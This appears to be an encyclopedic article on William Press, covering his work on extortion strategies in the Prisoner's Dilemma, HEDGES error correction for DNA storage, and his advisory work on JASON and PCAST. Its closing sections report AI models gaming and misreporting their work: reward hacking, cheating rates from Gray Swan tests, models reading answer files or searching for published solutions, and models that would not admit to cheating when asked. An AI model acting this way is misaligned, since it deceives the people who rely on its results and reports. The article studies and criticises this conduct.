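The mathematician Ethan Akin found a shorter route to the same result. In a long game, a player must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only she cooperates, only her opponent cooperates, and both defect. Let p₁ to p₄ be her chances of cooperating after each. Then, for any opponent,

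(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

She chooses the p's, so she can make the four coefficients proportional to any combination of the payoffs that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The equation then fixes that combination of the average scores.

A player's surplus is the points scored above the 1 that both get for mutual defection. If she wants three times her opponent's surplus, she sets her surplus minus three times his to zero. Dividing that combination by 26 turns it into workable probabilities, though any divisor of 13 or more would do.

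| Previous round | Her points, his points | Her surplus − 3 × his | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If he always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. Her switches between cooperating and defecting balance when she cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. She then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and he averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Her surplus is 2.73, three times his 0.91. If he always defects, both end up with 1. He can therefore raise his score only by raising hers three times as much, and full cooperation is his best reply.

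Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory would not help him, because against an opponent who remembers only one round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some strategy that remembers one round. She can also choose a strategy that sets his average score at any value from 1 to 3, though she cannot set her own.

In numerical experiments with an extortion factor of five, Press and Dyson let the opponent improve his score by small steps. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points to the extorting player's 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens. An opponent who understands what she is doing could refuse to cooperate and accept a loss, hoping for better terms. That only works if she is paying attention, so Dyson joked that the winning strategy was "to go to lunch".

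Press and Dyson knew of no earlier discovery of these strategies, but Adami and Hintze (2012) pointed out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that other researchers had found them before. Press and Dyson's 2012 paper made the strategies famous, and the word "extortion" attracted much of the attention. The mathematician Mike Shulman thought their paper groundbreaking, but the hype annoyed him, so he wrote *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012).

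### Extortion in a population

The "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is a single player who adjusts his strategy to raise his score. Natural selection works on populations, where a successful strategy soon meets copies of itself. When two extorters meet, each gets 1 point, because neither can have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero.

Suppose a population consists of the extorters from the example above and players who always cooperate. An extorter gets 3.73 from a cooperator but only 1 from another extorter. A cooperator gets 3 from another cooperator and 1.91 from an extorter. When extorters are rare, they do better than cooperators and spread, but they lose this advantage once they make up four-ninths of the population.

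Less trusting opponents can eliminate such strategies. Adami and Hintze studied a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two zero-determinant players get 2 each, so Pavlov takes over from any starting mixture. Adami and Hintze found one exception, in which zero-determinant players can recognize and cooperate with one another. These players can drive out players who always defect, provided they start with more than a fifth of the population. The researchers expected this advantage to be short-lived, since opponents could evolve to defeat the recognition.

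Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a different group of zero-determinant strategies, which they called generous, does well in populations. A generous player gets the full reward if both players always cooperate, and accepts the larger loss if the scores fall below that level. They simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion and could change only to other zero-determinant strategies. On average, these populations moved to generosity. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

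If a player is too generous, other strategies can take over. To prevent this under weak selection in a population of N players, the opponent's loss must be at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's own loss, which is just over half when N is large.

Extortion does better in some other settings. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution within one population but can help cooperation get started. It also does better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes inside it, because extorters then never meet each other. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that, in laboratory games between people and computers, extortion earned more than generosity when play was long enough and the people knew they were playing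 a computer. This fits Dyson's joke, since punishing a machine that will not change its strategy achieves little.

Press accepted the population results but disliked the pleasure people took in them. In his 2021 essay, he argues that words such as "good" and "generous" had made mathematics look like moral philosophy, and notes that extortion still beats the generous strategies one-on-one. He writes that he would use extortion himself in a fight for survival, and advises readers to do the same, "but just not too many of you". Even with that limit, his advice may be too strong as a general rule. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of tournament.

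### Storing data in DNA

The work with Dyson was a holiday project. With the biologists at Texas, Press also worked on a more practical problem, how to store computer files in synthetic DNA. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, so each letter can hold two bits, and a tiny sample can hold a great deal of data for a long time. But writing and reading DNA introduces errors. *HEDGES error-correcting code for DNA storage corrects indels and allows sequence constraints* (Press, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) described a way to correct them.

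Most error-correcting codes deal with substitutions, where one letter replaces another. More than half of the errors in DNA are insertions and deletions, which are harder to correct because they shift every letter after them. If a C replaces the first T in the strand GATCAGTC, the result is GACCAGTC, with one letter wrong, but if that T is lost, the result is GACAGTC, with every letter wrong from the third onwards. Nothing in the strand marks where the loss occurred. Earlier projects dealt with this by reading each strand many times and comparing the copies. This is wasteful, and it cannot correct a mistake made when the strand was produced unless the laboratory also produces the strand more than once.

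HEDGES ties each letter to its place and to what came before it. In the simplest version, each letter carries one bit of the message:

1. Number the letters A, C, G and T from 0 to 3.
2. Calculate a key from 0 to 3 using a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The inputs are the strand's identity number, the position of the current bit and several of the previous bits.
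3. Add the current bit, 0 or 1, to the key. If the total is 4, go back to 0. Write the letter with that number.

Once the program has decoded part of the message, it can calculate the next key, which leaves only two of the four letters possible. It tries both values of the bit, and for each it considers three cases: no shift, an inserted letter or a missing one. It penalizes any guess that requires an error. A wrong guess makes the later keys wrong too, and from then on, about half the time, neither possible letter matches. Penalties build up quickly on a wrong path, so the program goes back to a better one. If it cannot find a good path within a set number of guesses, it reports a failure.

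A standard method, the Reed–Solomon code, then corrects the remaining errors. It works across groups of 255 strands, 32 of which carry check data, and can correct up to 16 wrong bytes or fill in 32 missing ones in each set of 255 bytes. It can do this because HEDGES has already removed the shifts, leaving only wrong or missing data.

Press and colleagues tested the code on 5,865 synthetic strands, each 300 letters long. Of these, 4,590 carried HEDGES data in 18 groups, at six densities. The error rate was about 1.3% in untreated DNA and 3.6% after they introduced mutations. The program recovered all 18 groups from the untreated sample without error, after reading each strand about three times on average. It recovered 16 from the mutated sample. Both failures were at the highest density, 1.5 bits per letter.

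AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers identify a novel approach for data storage in DNA* (2020) reports that the stored text was *The Wizard of Oz* and that all the information survived although heat and humidity destroyed the strands. In the paper itself, however, heat was a milder test than the chemical mutations. Eight hours at 50 °C raised the error rate only to 1.5%, and Press and colleagues left the heated samples out of their further analysis.

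The paper's largest claim, that HEDGES could recover an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) without error, comes from a statistical model. For DNA with 7 to 10% errors, this would require storing only half a bit per letter. From the results on mutated DNA, Press and colleagues estimated that an uncorrectable error would occur about once in 6 million gigabytes at one bit per letter, but once in 490 bytes at 1.5 bits. Cost was a more immediate obstacle than errors. At the 2020 price of $0.001 per letter, writing one megabyte at one bit per letter would cost about $8,000, not counting the check data.

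Other researchers have since used HEDGES as a benchmark. In 2023, *DNA-Aeon provides flexible arithmetic coding for constraint adherence and error correction* tested a newer code against it and noted that the full HEDGES system works only in fixed blocks of 255 strands. In 2025, *Nanopore decoding with speed and versatility for data storage* used HEDGES as its baseline, partly because users can choose the density and avoid long runs of the same letter, which sequencing machines often misread.

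## What did he do as a government adviser, and what has he said about AI?

Press's longest advisory role has been with JASON, where he has served since 1977 and was chairman from 1995 to 1998. Its members, mostly university scientists with security clearances, meet each summer to answer technical questions from government agencies. In 1995 a JASON panel under the physicist Sidney Drell concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without even very small test explosions, and President Clinton then backed a complete test ban. Press did not help write the study, but he later helped run the programme at Los Alamos to keep the weapons reliable without such tests.

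Press's CV lists many other panels, including the Defense Science Board (1985–89) and groups that advised the head of the Navy and the director of central intelligence in the 1990s. From 2011 to 2025 he took part in talks on cybersecurity between American and Chinese experts. Much of this work was secret, but his part in the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is easier to trace because the council publishes its reports and lists who prepared them. President Obama appointed him to the council in 2009, and he was a vice chair from 2010 to 2017. President Biden reappointed him in 2021.

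### Big data and privacy

In January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, Obama asked for a review of big data and privacy. His counselor John Podesta led the policy work, and PCAST examined the technology. Press and Susan Graham, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-chaired the working group. The group reviewed the technical literature and consulted social scientists and lawyers (Drobnis, 2014, *PCAST Report on Big Data and Privacy Released*).

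The central argument of PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) is that governments cannot protect privacy mainly by limiting what companies collect. Some data are "born digital", such as the records a phone app keeps, and an inspector can in principle see when an app gathers more than it needs. Other data are "born analog", meaning that they come from a sensor, and they nearly always contain more than their purpose requires. For example, a home alarm that responds to gestures may use an ordinary phone camera, which also records faces. The extra detail has a legitimate use because it helps the alarm distinguish a gesture from the background. Combining several harmless data sets can also reveal private facts that were in none of them. Nobody can list those facts when the data are collected, because the algorithm that will find them may not exist yet.

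PCAST also doubted the usual privacy safeguards. Notice and consent, in which people agree to terms they are shown, was becoming unworkable as a basis for policy. Deletion is uncertain when copies exist in many places. Removing names gives weak protection because birth date, sex and postal code together can often identify one person. Eighty years of birth dates, two sexes and about 40,000 postal codes make some 2.3 billion combinations, for a population of about 320 million. If people were spread evenly over the combinations, about 87% of them would have a unique one. Real populations are less even, so the true figure is probably lower, but anyone with a second list that pairs names with these details could still identify a large share of the "anonymous" records.

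The council therefore recommended that policy focus on harmful uses of data, and that rules specify the intended outcome rather than the technology. It also called for more research on privacy technology and more training. Its last recommendation was that the country lead by example, for instance by buying cloud services that preserve privacy (summarized in Graham and Press, 2014, *PCAST Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy*).

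The technical analysis has lasted better than the policy advice. A regulator can see that a company collects location data more easily than it can see what the company does with them years later. Stored data can also leak. PCAST's own reasoning partly supports storing less, because if nobody can foresee what future algorithms will extract, nobody can foresee which uses will need regulating. The working group included Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, whose companies had an interest in the outcome. In 2016 the European Union instead passed a law limiting organizations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

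### Advice that someone can act on

Press learned from advising that recommendations must be actionable. The privacy report only partly meets that standard, because a White House office can accept advice like "Encourage increased education" without doing much.

PCAST's record while he was vice chair supports the lesson, but it also shows that a recommendation that is easy to carry out still needs the support of somebody with authority. In 2015 the council recommended that the Food and Drug Administration let shops sell basic hearing aids without a prescription, which the agency could do alone by changing one set of rules. Congress ordered the change in 2017, and sales began in 2022. PCAST cannot take all the credit, because the National Academies made a similar recommendation in 2016. That year PCAST also made equally specific recommendations about forensic evidence, such as bite marks, whose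 reliability it doubted. The attorney general declined to adopt them, although defence lawyers have cited the report in court ever since.

Press also seems to have disliked advice that left too little room for other ideas. At the last meeting of Obama's council, recorded in PCAST's *Public Meeting Transcript* (2017), Mundie presented a plan for keeping the American lead in semiconductors. The plan matched large problems, such as detecting new biological threats or modelling the weather at a resolution of one kilometre, with technologies that might solve them. Press asked whether the pairings were prescriptive, or whether a company or university with a better idea could "mix and match". Mundie answered that they were only examples.

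### What is science worth?

Press was president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2012–13. In his presidential address, given in Boston in February 2013 and later published in *Science*, he asked what is special about science and how much a country should spend on it. He argued, largely on economic grounds, that research drives growth but private investors fund too little research.

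One reason he gave was that a company that pays for a basic discovery usually cannot keep most of the benefit, because competitors can use it too. The other was that a few discoveries produce most of the returns. Suppose one project in a thousand pays back 3,000 times its cost and the rest pay nothing. The average return is three times the investment, but an investor who can afford only ten projects has a 99% chance of losing everything. A government that funds 10,000 projects can expect about ten successes, and its chance of having none is below one in 20,000.

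This is a strong argument for some kind of public funding, but it does not establish how much, because a high average return on past research does not show what the next billion dollars will earn.

### The 2024 report on AI in research

In his executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, Biden asked PCAST to report on the potential role of AI in research on "major societal and global challenges". He assigned national security, jobs, education and other effects of AI to other bodies. The working group said in the slides for the public meeting, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), that these broader effects were outside the scope of its report.

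The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the group. Press was one of eight other members, along with Saul Perlmutter, who had led the rival supernova team in 1998. Four of the ten worked for Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft or Google Cloud, which sell the chips and computing services that AI research needs. The full council of 28 discussed the report on April 23, 2024, and the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024) announced it six days later. It made five recommendations:

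1. **Share AI resources.** Congress should fully fund the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, models and data. It was then a small pilot that ran on donated resources.
2. **Open federal data.** Approved researchers should get secure access to more government data sets, and agencies should enforce the rules on sharing data from research they fund.
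3. **Fund joint research.** Agencies should support work on AI that brings together universities, companies and government laboratories.
4. **Require responsible use.** Scientists who apply for grants should explain how they will supervise any automated process and deal with the risk of biased, false or unrepeatable results.
5. **Try new ways of working.** Agencies should encourage experiments in combining human researchers with AI assistants, without trying to automate as much as possible.

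The first recommendation passes Press's test best, since it names a programme and asks for money. The fifth is closer to an attitude.

In the report, PCAST was optimistic about AI but cautious about trusting its output. It warned that nobody can guarantee a model's answers are correct without external verification, and it listed bias in the training data among the main problems.

The discussion on April 23 was more sceptical in places than the slides. According to one slide, AI had predicted millions of new stable materials. Frances Arnold, one of the council's chairs, asked how anyone would verify such results. Greene replied that nobody in her field, which studies materials with strongly interacting electrons, believed that Google DeepMind's discoveries would help to find new materials of that kind. Tao said laboratory experiments would be the final test. For mathematics, he recommended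 formal verification, in which a separate program checks every step of a proof.

### What Press said about AI tools

The official minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), paraphrase Press's remarks in the same discussion. He praised the report for emphasizing that scientists will have to learn to use AI responsibly, then described an experiment of his own. He had asked a large language model, an AI system that can write prose and computer code, for a program to analyse a large quantity of public census data. He then asked the model how he could check whether the program might introduce biases into the results. The model wrote a second program to look for biases in the first program's output.

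According to the minutes, Press concluded that today's AI tools are "ethically neutral". He meant that they are not inevitably biased and that, unlike human authors, they have no "pride of ownership" to hinder them in checking their own work.

These were Press's own views, not the council's. PCAST wanted someone or something outside the model to verify its results, while in Press's example the same model wrote both the analysis and the check. The two positions are compatible if an outside check follows the self-check, but the minutes do not record him mentioning one. His account is a single anecdote, and the minutes leave out which model he used, what biases the second program tested for and whether it found any.

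This kind of check is weakest when the model misinterprets the data. The Census Bureau's public samples of individual records come with weights, because each record stands for a different number of people. If a model's program ignores the weights, its bias check may ignore them too and compare one set of wrong figures with another. Comparing the results with the bureau's published totals would probably expose the mistake. A program that works only on the output can't find people who are missing from the data. The bureau estimates that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5%.

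In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 programs contain a serious error and a check catches 80% of them, so two bad programs get through. But if half of the errors come from misunderstandings also built into the check, it misses all five of those and one of the other five, so six get through.

### Do models check themselves honestly?

Besides pride, training could lead a model to hide a mistake. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that pass a test, and a model can learn from this to pass the test without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

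Tao described the problem to a House subcommittee on December 1, 2026. In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026), he cited many known cases of AI tools gaming their metrics, stretching mathematical models far beyond their safe range, or misinterpreting "or even falsified data" to reach their goals. He added that human scientists do these things too, but that safeguards designed for human fraud and error "may be grossly inadequate" for a highly capable model. He gave no specific examples or rates, so his testimony is expert judgment and does not measure how common the problem is.

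For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which each one cheated. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives Gray Swan's figures for several more models, including the two worst.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
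|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary too widely for any single statement about "AI tools" to be right. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even at the lowest rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% a run, a scientist who gave the model a hundred tasks like Gray Swan's would have about a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating.

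Gray Swan's figures cover how models do a task, while Press's claim was about what happens when someone asks them to check it. The nearest thing to a direct test of his claim comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. This result counts against Press's claim, because even if the models lacked pride of ownership, most did not give an honest account of their work.

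Giving instructions beforehand works better, but doesn't prevent all cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing system. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models an instruction made things worse.

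Press's remark is more defensible if read as narrowly as he made it. He was speaking about the tools of April 2024 and a request that produced a program he could read and run. A false assurance in words is hard to test, but anyone who can program can see what a bias check does and try it on data with a known bias. Tao told Congress that AI excels at work that people can check quickly and reliably, and much of programming is like that. Cheating is probably also more likely on cybersecurity tests, which have a hidden answer to find, than in a census analysis with no score. A human analyst might well resent the question or defend the original program, whereas the model produced a check within the same conversation.

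The self-check is therefore worth requesting, since it takes little effort and may find real errors, but a clean result is weak evidence that there are none. Press was well placed to judge the program he got, after decades of writing and explaining such code. A user who doesn't examine how either program works has much less protection against errors.

### PCAST since January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. PCAST had already delivered its report, but the policy behind the report was no longer in force. The NAIRR survived, but the administration's July 2025 AI plan called for a "lean and sustainable" version, whereas the council had wanted it fully funded.

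Trump re-established PCAST by executive order three days after revoking Biden's order (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). The council then had no members for fourteen months. Trump appointed its first members on March 25, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026).

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Trump had set up a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the new PCAST, a topic much closer to the subjects that the 2024 group had left out. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report is to cover cybersecurity and critical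 infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days for its own work.

Press's term on the council ended in 2025. Tao has since called for strenuous testing and regulation of new models, but Press has made no known public statement on regulation, catastrophic risk from AI, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. His April 2024 remarks were about a research tool and do not show his position on any of these questions.
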